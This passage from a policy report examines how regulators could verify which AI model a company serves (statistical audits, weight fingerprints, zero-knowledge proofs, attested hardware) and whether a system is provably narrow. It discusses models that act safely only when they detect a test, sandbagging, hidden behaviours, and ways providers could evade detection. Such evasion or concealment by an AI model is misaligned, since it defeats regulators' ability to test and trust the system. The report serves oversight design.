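Gao and colleagues then checked 31 services at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven services, from five companies, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. One service's answers differed from the real Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The test cannot show why a service differs, and quantisation or a wrong setting could explain many of the results. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest.

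Model size hardly matters, because the tester needs only the model's answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to resellers that claimed to offer leading closed models. It reports that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official service, but that the test found no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of maths problems. The Gemini result does not certify the reseller, because the test covers only the questions asked.

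For a closed model, a regulator would have to collect the trusted sample during the official test. The regulator should access the model the same way customers do, because the earlier comparison found differences between chatbots and their developer interfaces even without any sign of cheating.

### Fingerprints of the weights

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different code, and no one knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. If the tester records the fingerprint of the tested weights, the developer cannot later present other weights as the tested ones.

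Fingerprinting is quick even for the largest models. At one gigabyte a second, a plausible speed for an ordinary server, fingerprinting a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 140 gigabytes would take less than three minutes. A model ten times as large would take about 23 minutes.

But a fingerprint identifies a file, so a regulator who sees only the model's answers, as customers do, cannot check it. An inspector could check it against the weights loaded on the company's servers. Lim and Yong (2026) write in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment of this kind binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". The fingerprint also doesn't cover the system prompt and filters unless the developer includes those files.

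### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can connect the fingerprint to an answer. It convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Whereas the oblivious audit commits a provider to a list of answers, the method of South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, commits it to a model:

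1. The developer translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions and publishes the fingerprint of its weights.
2. It runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way.
3. For each answer, it produces a proof that the fingerprinted weights give that answer.
4. It publishes these proofs, or combines them into one proof of the score.
5. Later, a customer or regulator can pick a live answer and demand a proof that the same weights produce it.

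A developer that used another model would fail the last step unless the tested model would have given the same answer. Developers can still reply to customers immediately, because they can make the proof afterwards.

The obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs, since each token a language model writes requires its own proof. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, generating one proof took about 46 minutes, though checking it took less than three seconds.

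Later systems are much faster. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) credits a system called zkLLM with the first proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model, and reports that another system takes 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

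The largest model with any such proof by late 2026 appears to be Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and that proof was partial. Lim and Yong divided the calculation into 163 parts and proved five: the first, the last and three chosen at random. Proving these took 1,259 seconds, and checking took 46. If exactly one of the 161 parts between the first and last were false, the chance of catching it would be 3 in 161, or about 1.9%. The random parts must be chosen after the provider has committed to the whole calculation, since otherwise the provider could keep trying until the selection missed the false part. The prototype doesn't guarantee that the weights stay secret, so it is not a zero-knowledge proof.

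Most of these systems also apply their proofs to a simplified copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In Lim and Yong's tests on a small model, the copy and the original chose the same next token about 85% of the time. Song's method instead checks the calculations of the model as deployed, and its commitment covers hidden prompts and reasoning settings. It took 450 seconds to prove a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and had only partial results for models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

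Song designed the method to catch providers that cheat to save computing. At its default settings, the method would accept a response in which the provider had replaced just under half of the tokens. A developer evading a safety rule may be willing to run the full calculation and then change a few words, which could turn a refusal into a dangerous answer. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive and still allow short changes.

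### Sealed hardware

Attestation is technical evidence that a particular model or program ran on a particular machine. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to obtain it from a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter. The developer sends in an encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and grading code. The test runs inside the environment, and the hardware signs a record containing the score and the fingerprints of the model, questions and code, which then goes into a public log.

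Customers' questions later go to another sealed environment, which stops if the model's fingerprint does not match the log. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the audited model and its score. The method also helps keep a test secret, because the developer never sees the test questions. It also hides the model's weights from the auditor.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, quantised to 4 bits. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A GPU running the unquantised model outside a sealed environment produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the sealed version was about 110 times slower and 48 times more expensive. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU, since the same quantised model cost $2.61 on them without the seal. The researchers expect that suitable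 GPUs could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

Everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker, which in this trial was Amazon. A developer that designed its own chips would be vouching for itself. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that attestation for AI regulation still needs research and development. Attackers have repeatedly broken into earlier sealed environments, and some can extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. The largest models need many GPUs, and Ansari, drawing on earlier sources, reports that sealed GPUs could not yet work together, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would allow this.

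### A model that changes every week

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot in January, records its fingerprint and keeps a sample of its answers to ordinary questions. The company then updates the model every week, and the regulator samples live answers through ordinary accounts.

After the first update, the model no longer matches the January fingerprint, and a proof or attestation tied to that fingerprint would fail. The statistical test would probably detect the change too. But the regulator cannot tell from these results whether the new model is more dangerous. D may be large only because the writing style changed, or small even though the model has gained a new skill that the questions did not test.

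The regulator could require the company to register the fingerprint of each version and test it again. In the sealed prototype, a test using 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80. That is practical every week for a small model, but a full evaluation lasting 20 working days is not. A workable rule might require a short test every week and a full one whenever the model differs greatly from the last version that had a full test. Comparing each version only with the previous week's would miss a series of small changes that add up.

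A dishonest company could register one version and serve another. The table shows how well each method would detect this, assuming the regulator has a trusted sample from the registered version.

| What the company does | Statistical comparison | Fingerprint alone | Full proof of sampled answers | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves everyone a smaller model | Very likely detects it | Detects it only if an inspector checks the servers | Detects it | Detects it |
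| Serves an unregistered fine-tuned version | Often detects it | Detects it only if an inspector checks the servers | Detects it if an answer changes | Detects it |
| Changes the system prompt or a filter | Detects it if the sampled answers change enough | Misses it unless the fingerprint covers those files | Detects it only if the proof covers them | Detects it only if the signed record covers them |
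| Sends 5% of requests to another model | Usually misses it | Detects it only if an inspector finds the other model | Detects it if the sample includes a changed answer | Detects it for customers who check their records |
| Registers a model with a hidden behaviour | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The statistical test is weak against partial switching because D measures a squared distance. Sending 5% of requests to another model reduces D to 0.05², or 1/400, of its value for a complete switch. Proofs are better at detecting this, since 59 randomly chosen answers have a 95% chance of including at least one from the other model. But if each answer had 200 tokens and each token took 150 seconds to prove, the 59 proofs would take about 20 days of machine time, even for a model with 8 billion parameters. The company could also send only its business customers to the other model,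 which the regulator could not detect using ordinary accounts.

A test that wrongly flags an honest company 1% of the time has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in 52 weekly checks. The regulator should therefore repeat a failed test before accusing the company, which is easy because each test costs less than $1.

### The right model can still pass the wrong test

Volkswagen could have passed an identity check, because the cheating software was in the cars it sold as well as those regulators tested. A model that behaves safely only when it recognises a test would also have the same fingerprint in the laboratory and in use. A proof would correctly show that the model gave safe answers in the test, and sealed hardware would sign those answers. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of a test result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

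Fixing the model's identity with a recorded fingerprint stops a company from switching models after an audit and preserves evidence. If someone finds a hidden behaviour two years later, investigators can check whether a saved copy matches the fingerprint and test it for the behaviour. If they find it, the developer can't blame a later update.

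## Can a developer prove that a system is too narrow to fall under a rule?

A fingerprint can show that customers get the model a regulator tested, but not that the tests found everything the model can do. If a rule applies only to models with a certain dangerous ability, a developer can escape it by hiding the ability. A regulator could instead treat every system as general, meaning able to work across many subjects, unless its developer showed that it was narrow. A low score on a virology test would then not help the developer, because the developer would have to show that the model cannot do virology.

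The regulator needs proof that a system is narrow, in the form of a checkable argument that it cannot work outside a stated domain. Test scores are not enough, because a developer could make a broadly capable model fail at everything except chess.

### Who has to prove what

The European Commission already applies a mild form of this presumption. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the law firm Bird & Bird's summary of the 2025 guidelines. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would exceed it, so the presumption covers some models small enough to run on a phone.

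A developer can challenge the presumption that its model is general-purpose by showing that the model performs too few tasks competently. The Commission can also, in exceptional cases, treat a model below 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose. Models built only to transcribe speech or fill in missing parts of an image fall outside the definition even above that threshold, as does a model that turns a user's own lyrics into a song.

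These exclusions are sensible, but they confuse purpose with ability. The Act's definition concerns what a model can do, whereas "built only to transcribe" describes what its developer wanted. A model's purpose usually matches its abilities, but a developer could teach a general language model to accept audio and then sell it for transcription. That product would still have broad abilities despite its narrow purpose.

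Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, puts the burden of proof on the developer. He proposes strict liability for AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous, so its developer would pay for any harm it caused, even without being at fault. The developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is narrow, weak or passive, that it used little compute, or that it is guaranteed to be safe. Credible estimates would be enough for a claim about compute. For the other claims, a government agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the developer's safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter on the essay's website, argues that this would encourage developers to keep good records as well as to build safer systems.

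Aguirre calls a system narrow if its developer specifically designed and trained it for a small, fixed set of tasks. His definition of "passive" also requires that a system remain passive "even under modest modification". The definition of "narrow" needs the same condition, since a little fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model didn't show before. Elsewhere he does count a significant ability to learn new tasks as a sign of generality.

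He also classifies some well-known systems by the three properties. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and MuZero learned to play board games and Atari video games. A dash means he does not classify the system on that property.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Expert-level intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not strong | Strong | Not strong |
| AlphaFold | – | Not strong | Strong |
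| MuZero | – | Strong | Strong |
| Self-driving cars | Strong | Not strong | – |

Under Aguirre's scheme, a developer could train a system that is strong in one property without needing permission. If the system is strong in two, the developer would have to register before training, then pass independent audits and get a safety case approved before release. MuZero's developer would therefore face stricter requirements than the developer of GPT-4, which can write about almost anything. MuZero's training method is general, but each trained network plays only one game. A rule about narrowness has to specify whether it applies to the method or to the trained weights, and a regulator worried about what a product can do should examine the weights.

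*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, proposes a draft treaty with a stricter presumption. The treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. If a developer broke these limits without authorisation, the other parties would assume that it was trying to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The developer would have no chance to prove afterwards that its system was narrow. The treaty would accommodate specific applications such as self-driving cars, but a developer that needed more compute than the limits allow would have to ask for permission first.

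The draft also reverses the burden of proof for training methods. Above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list, so a new method would be banned until the treaty's technical body added it to the list. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent something that doesn't count as machine learning. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

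The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to automate AI research and to hack into computers, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece in Reason. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

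With a list like this, someone has to show that a system has one of the traits, so a developer still gains by hiding them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, partly addresses this by defining superintelligence to include systems that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A tester who restored hidden abilities with a little fine-tuning would have good evidence that the system could easily be modified in this way.

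Unlike a test of narrowness, a list of traits also covers narrow systems that are dangerous, but it may cover too much. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, so the bill would apparently outlaw them. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

### Restricting inputs and outputs

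A developer could argue that a system is narrow by citing limits on its inputs and outputs, limits on its size or architecture, formal verification, or limits on its training data. Limits on inputs and outputs are the easiest to prove.

Suppose a chess engine accepts only a board position, and a short conventional program blocks any output that isn't a legal move. No chess position has more than 218 legal moves, so one move can carry at most log₂ 218, or about 7.8 bits. Over a game of 40 moves, the engine could send at most about 310 bits, or roughly 39 characters of text. A 200-token reply from a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry more than 3,300 bits. Even if the engine contained hidden knowledge of virology, its moves could convey very little of it.

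This argument requires no knowledge of the network, because it depends only on the program that checks the moves. It therefore proves nothing about the weights themselves, and the guarantee would no longer hold if somebody connected them to a different interface. The developer would also have to show, perhaps by attestation, that the weights run only behind the checking program. The developer could not use this argument for weights that people can download.

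Text outputs are harder to restrict, because text can be about anything. A format check cannot distinguish a transcript of a spoken question from an answer to it. The Commission's image-repair example has a similar problem, since the missing part of a picture could contain writing. Transcription and image-repair models may well be narrow, but their developers need other evidence to show it.

### Restricting size and architecture

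A network cannot store more information than its weights can hold. With 10 million weights at 8 bits each, the limit is 10 megabytes, far too little for the contents of a large library. This limit applies whatever the developer intends, and an auditor can check the file's size in seconds.

A system's small size is better evidence that it lacks broad knowledge than that it lacks a particular piece of knowledge. A page of dangerous instructions takes up only a few kilobytes and would fit easily into the 10 megabytes. The limit doesn't help with a large language model, since 70 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 140 gigabytes.

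Architecture can rule out some behaviour too. An image classifier that can output only 1,000 fixed labels cannot write a letter or operate a computer. But people can often remove the last layer of such a network and train a new one, so this argument also holds only if nobody changes the system.

### Formal verification

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Such a proof can cover every input in a stated range, whereas a test only samples the system's behaviour. A proof would therefore settle cases like the faulty addition program, which has so few errors that trillions of random questions could miss them.

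The simplest method calculates the range of values that each number inside a network can take. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), and a and b each lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The verifier repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has limits for the final output.

These limits are often too loose to be useful in a deep network. An exact method can instead consider every combination of neurons being on or off, but 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed a way to avoid checking most of them. They used it on networks with 300 neurons each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a certain score always stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant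 and much slower.

Later tools can handle larger networks, but proving narrowness also requires a specification written in terms of the network's inputs, outputs or weights. "This score never exceeds the limit" can be written that way, but "this model knows no virology" can't, because nobody can list every text that would count as virology or say exactly which patterns of weights would amount to knowing it. So nobody can yet prove that a large network lacks a concept.

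A developer can realistically prove claims about formats and numerical bounds, for example that a medical device never recommends more than a maximum dose. Such claims are usually easier to prove about a small program that checks a neural network's output than about the network itself.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

For a large language model, restricted training data is the most promising of the four grounds. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first filtered out text on biology that could help somebody make a weapon, and this did not noticeably damage the models' unrelated abilities.

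The researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this substantially, outperforming existing safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. Cedar, the broadly sandbagging model in the auditing game, needed only one worked example to perform well because it already had the abilities.

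However, this protection depends on how much compute fine-tuning takes. By the 6ND formula, fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or around nine hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed. Someone with suitable text and access to the weights could afford to fine-tune it for much longer.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. A developer that bases its claim on training data would therefore also have to restrict the system's tools and inputs.

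These models were not narrow either, because filtering had removed one subject and left the rest. Filtering can support a claim that a model does not know a particular subject. To show that a model can do only one thing, a developer would have to start with no data and add only what the task requires.

Training only on narrow data may not be enough to produce a good model. *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reports experiments with networks trained on parity problems (whether a set of bits has an odd number of ones), some of which built on simpler problems. A network sometimes needed training on a wide range of problems to learn a narrow skill, because learning the simpler problems helped it learn the harder ones.

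They also tried to extract narrow models from general ones by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. The skills were often not confined to separate parts that they could keep or delete. Pruning could still outperform distillation, so extracting a narrow model may be worthwhile, but an auditor could not assume that pruning had removed all the unwanted skills.

Parity problems are artificial, and some narrow systems, such as chess engines, learn well from narrow data. Still, the result gives an honest developer a good reason to train a specialised model on broad data. A dishonest developer could give the same reason, and it would be hard to refute.

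Another option is unlearning, in which a developer trains a general model and then tries to remove a skill, but the evidence for this is weaker. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned a model on just ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities that a leading method had supposedly removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, had more success by adding distillation, which meant training a new network on the outputs of the model that had gone through unlearning. The new network copied that model's behaviour without acquiring its hidden abilities. Unlearning alone should therefore not qualify a system for an exemption, but auditors might consider unlearning followed by distillation.

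### Can an auditor check the training data?

To rely on a claim about training data, an auditor has to know that the list of data contains nothing it shouldn't, that the list is complete, and that the weights came from training on that data.

A dataset's contents are hard to check mostly because of its size. Suppose that a dataset has a billion documents, 1,000 of which are about dangerous virology. An auditor who read documents at random would need to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. A classifier could check every document, but if it caught 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would miss 50 dangerous documents and flag about a million harmless ones. The developer could delete everything flagged, since it would lose only about 0.1% of its data.

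It is harder to show that the model's weights came from that data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer record its data, the random choices in its training and the versions of the model that it saved along the way. An auditor can then repeat a short stretch of the training and check that it leads from one saved version to the next. The paper also describes a check that takes less computation. A model briefly fits its most recent training examples unusually well, so the auditor can test whether a saved version had recently been trained on the listed data.

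But a model trained on everything on the list may also have been trained on something else. Suppose a developer divides a training run of 15 trillion tokens into 1,000 equal stretches and secretly adds forbidden text to one of them. An auditor who repeats 10 stretches, using 1% of the original training compute, has a 1% chance of including the one with the forbidden text. Adding 300 million tokens, as many as in the biology experiment, would make a stretch of 15 billion tokens only 2% longer.

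The list of training data also has to cover all training from the start. If the developer built on another company's weights, the model may have learned things from data the developer never saw. Text written by a general model can also teach the system more than the text's topic suggests, so the auditor would need to know which models wrote any synthetic data.

An auditor can get some further evidence by briefly fine-tuning the model on the forbidden subject and comparing how fast it learns with how fast a model known to lack knowledge of the subject does. As in the auditing game, the result isn't conclusive.

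Reversing the burden of proof makes these imperfect checks more useful. A regulator has to prove that a developer added forbidden text before punishing the developer for it, but can refuse an exemption because the records for one stretch of training are missing or do not match. This gives developers a reason to keep complete records from the start, as Aguirre hopes.

### A chess engine, a protein model and a coding assistant

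A developer could make a strong case that a conventional chess engine is narrow. Its inputs and outputs are tiny, its network can be too small to hold broad knowledge, and its training data consists of chess positions, which an auditor can recognise automatically. If a program checks each move, it is straightforward to prove that the engine makes only legal ones. The exemption should cover only this network running behind this checking program, not everything sold for playing chess. A large language model can also play chess, but it would meet only the restriction on outputs.

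A developer can make nearly as good a case for a model that predicts protein structures. It takes in a sequence of amino acids and returns the positions of atoms, and its training data is mostly sequences and structures. Since it does not generate language, images or video, the Commission would not presume that it is general-purpose, however much compute it used.

A narrow system can still be dangerous. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) showed this for a neighbouring field in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. Their company had a model that designed molecules for medicines and normally avoided toxic ones. When they made it favour toxicity instead, it took less than six hours to propose 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. The model could not hold a conversation or write a program, but it was dangerous within its one subject,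 and proving that it was narrow would not have reduced that danger.

An exemption for narrow systems should therefore remove only the duties that exist because a system is general. Under Aguirre's scheme, for example, AlphaFold would need no permission for training, but its duties at release would still depend on its risk and use. The Sanders and Casar bill could ban a narrow biological model if it helped with weapon design.

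The draft treaty could have the opposite flaw of covering narrow systems. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) report in *Simulating 500 Million Years of Evolution with a Language Model* that ESM3, a model of protein sequences, structures and functions, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is just over the treaty's limit. If somebody trained a similar model without authorisation, the parties would have to assume it was an attempt to build superintelligence.

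A coding assistant is labelled as narrow, but it fails on all four grounds. It reads requests in ordinary language and writes text. It typically has billions of weights, and its developer has usually trained it on a broad mixture of text, because a programmer's request may concern accounting, medicine or anything else software deals with. No specification can fully separate code that tests a website's security from code that attacks it.

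OpenAI sold GPT-5.3-Codex for coding but treated it as High in cybersecurity, which shows that a system can do more than its label suggests. Coding ability is also useful in AI research, which largely consists of writing and running programs. Reason reports that the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A strong coding assistant could therefore have the first of the bill's precursor traits even if its developer described it as a tool for one profession.

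### Ways round a narrowness rule

A developer could assemble a general system from separate models that transcribe speech, search documents, rank possible plans and write replies. Each model might qualify as narrow when an auditor examines it alone, although together they could answer questions on almost any subject. An auditor could instead assess the whole system that a customer uses, but the customer or another company may have connected the parts.

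Aguirre's rules for counting compute trace an output back through every calculation that could have affected it, including the training of every network involved. A system of ten models would count as one, and the count for a distilled model would include its teacher's compute. This would close the gap that the EU's rules leave for distilled models. But Aguirre stops the count where a person has significantly changed the input. A developer could put a person between two of its models to keep the first model's compute out of the count, much as a firm might put a human decision-maker abroad between its AI and its European customers.

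A developer could also put a general model behind a narrow interface. An airline's assistant may refuse to discuss anything except flights, even though the underlying model could discuss any subject. These refusals come from training or filters, and users often find ways around them. The restriction is much weaker than the chess engine's because the assistant is still allowed to produce free text.

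The EU's rules are fairly strong on this point. If a company builds a general-purpose model and sells it only as part of a system, the AI Act treats the model as if it were also on the market. A narrow interface would therefore not free the developer from its duties for the model. Bird & Bird regret that the guidelines quote this provision without explaining its limits.

A system can also become broader after it receives an exemption. Its developer might add a search tool, connect another model or train it further on new data. An exemption should therefore apply to a particular fingerprint, set of tools and interface, and lapse when any of them changes. This would be easy for the developer of a chess engine that changes twice a year but a serious burden for a company that updates its product every week, though most such companies probably could not prove that their products were narrow anyway.

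### What it costs to exclude general systems

Many useful AI systems are general, and customers often want them for that reason. A doctor may use the same assistant to summarise a paper, translate a letter and check a calculation. That assistant would fail a strict test of narrowness, and splitting it into three narrow products would make it less useful and might not make it safer.

Scher and colleagues accept losing some beneficial AI abilities under their treaty because they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction. They would let people keep using current AI applications, so the only benefits lost would be those that future general systems would have added. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will still think the treaty gives up too much, and better proofs that a system is narrow would not settle that disagreement.

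Aguirre's version is less restrictive, because a general system could still qualify for ordinary liability if it were weak or passive. The doctor's assistant, for example, might qualify if it could not do much without supervision. But the exemption for weak systems encourages sandbagging, because weakness is much harder to prove than a restriction on outputs.

Small developers should also be able to afford to make the case. A hobbyist with a chess program, for example, should not have to hire an accredited auditor to prove that the program is narrow. A compute threshold, like those in the Commission's presumption and the draft treaty, can exempt small projects, so that only developers with enough money to train larger systems have to make the case. Standard safety cases for common types of system would also lower the cost, because the second developer of a transcription model could reuse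 most of the first one's argument.

How strict the test should be depends on the consequences of failing it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a transcription company that cannot prove its model is narrow mainly has to produce more documentation, so the regulator can refuse doubtful claims without doing much harm. The Sanders and Casar bill has prison sentences of up to 20 years. If a law with such penalties also made developers prove that their systems were narrow, they would need a way to get a binding answer before they started training.

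## What would make honest testing the cheaper choice?

A developer that could hide an ability, swap a model or withhold a training record has less reason to do so if cheating costs more than it saves. Let G be what the developer gains by evading a test, p the chance that someone catches it, and F the penalty. Cheating pays when

G > pF.

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would gain $50 million by evading a test, because it would avoid a delayed release. A $1 million fine would not deter the developer, which would come out $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million, enough to deter evasion if the chance of detection were above 50/600, or about 8.3%.

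Fines deter less when they are paid later. If the developer discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $600 million fine paid six years from now is worth about $339 million today, and the chance of detection needed to make honest testing cheaper rises to about 15%.

Guo, Parlane and Ryan, in *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry*, a working paper on carmakers' use of defeat devices, add that a firm that gets caught also has to comply after all, so it loses what it had saved. Cheating then pays only if

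(1 − p)G > pF.

The $600 million fine now deters evasion if the chance of detection is above 7.7%, and even the $1 million fine would deter it if that chance were above 98%. The simpler formula probably fits AI better, because a developer that released a model six months early keeps most of the customers it won, even if it is caught.

Competition increases the incentive to cheat. If testing honestly would also lose the developer $100 million in business to its rivals, G is $150 million, and by the second formula the required chance of detection rises to 20%. In the model of Guo and colleagues, two competing firms may both install a defeat device even though both would be better off if neither did. Higher penalties always discourage cheating in this model. Better monitoring usually does too, but it can encourage cheating by a firm that is good at innovating, if firms can gain a lot by taking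 each other's customers.

### What the current laws can fine

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the California, New York and Illinois laws all allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

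| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter the $50 million evasion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 8.3% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No chance is high enough |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No chance is high enough for a single violation |
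| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No chance is high enough for a single violation |

Under the New York and Illinois maximums, a state would have to prove 18 separate violations before a developer's fines exceeded $50 million.

Fines of this size are better suited to paperwork violations. If skipping a report saves a developer $200,000, a $1 million fine is a deterrent once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. But Illinois applies the same maximum to a developer that breaks its own safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and those violations could be worth far more to the developer.

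Private lawsuits add little under these laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private suits under their acts, and in California only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties. Other laws still apply, as California's unfair-competition suit against OpenAI shows.

Lost trust could cost more than the fines. With a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million fine, the developer in the example would have to expect to lose another $499 million in business and legal costs if caught before honest testing became cheaper. A loss of that size, 2.5% of its annual revenue, is plausible for a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but less plausible if customers like the product and the violation concerns a risk to other people.

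### The Gujarat trial

Nobody can punish a violation until someone finds it, and regulators often leave the search to auditors hired by the company being regulated. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already limited an auditor to at most three years in a row at the same plant, and an auditor could lose its certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

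The trial covered 473 plants over two years and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

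Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, but the repeated measurements found 59% of plants above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

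Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in waste water and at the dirtiest plants. Part of this fall reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Accurate reports probably changed behaviour mainly at the dirtiest plants because those plants were the most likely to face a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

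Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. The researchers also warn that the benefits might shrink over a longer period if auditors and re-checkers started colluding.

### What carries over to AI

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client, in AI as elsewhere. Paying auditors from a common fund and not letting the companies they audit choose them would address this problem in any industry.

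Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and the people who re-check an audit might be the auditor's former colleagues. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. For complex cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

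Measurement is the harder problem. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar results, but two competent teams can get very different results from the same AI model, as they did with GPT-4 Turbo on one security benchmark. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with a second team, both teams might choose the same standard tests and miss the same hidden ability. A regulator could instead give auditors some models in which it had hidden abilities, as in the UK institute's auditing game, and pay them according to how many they found. That would reward skill at finding known kinds of concealment, though a developer might use a new kind.

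### Designing a test that expects cheating

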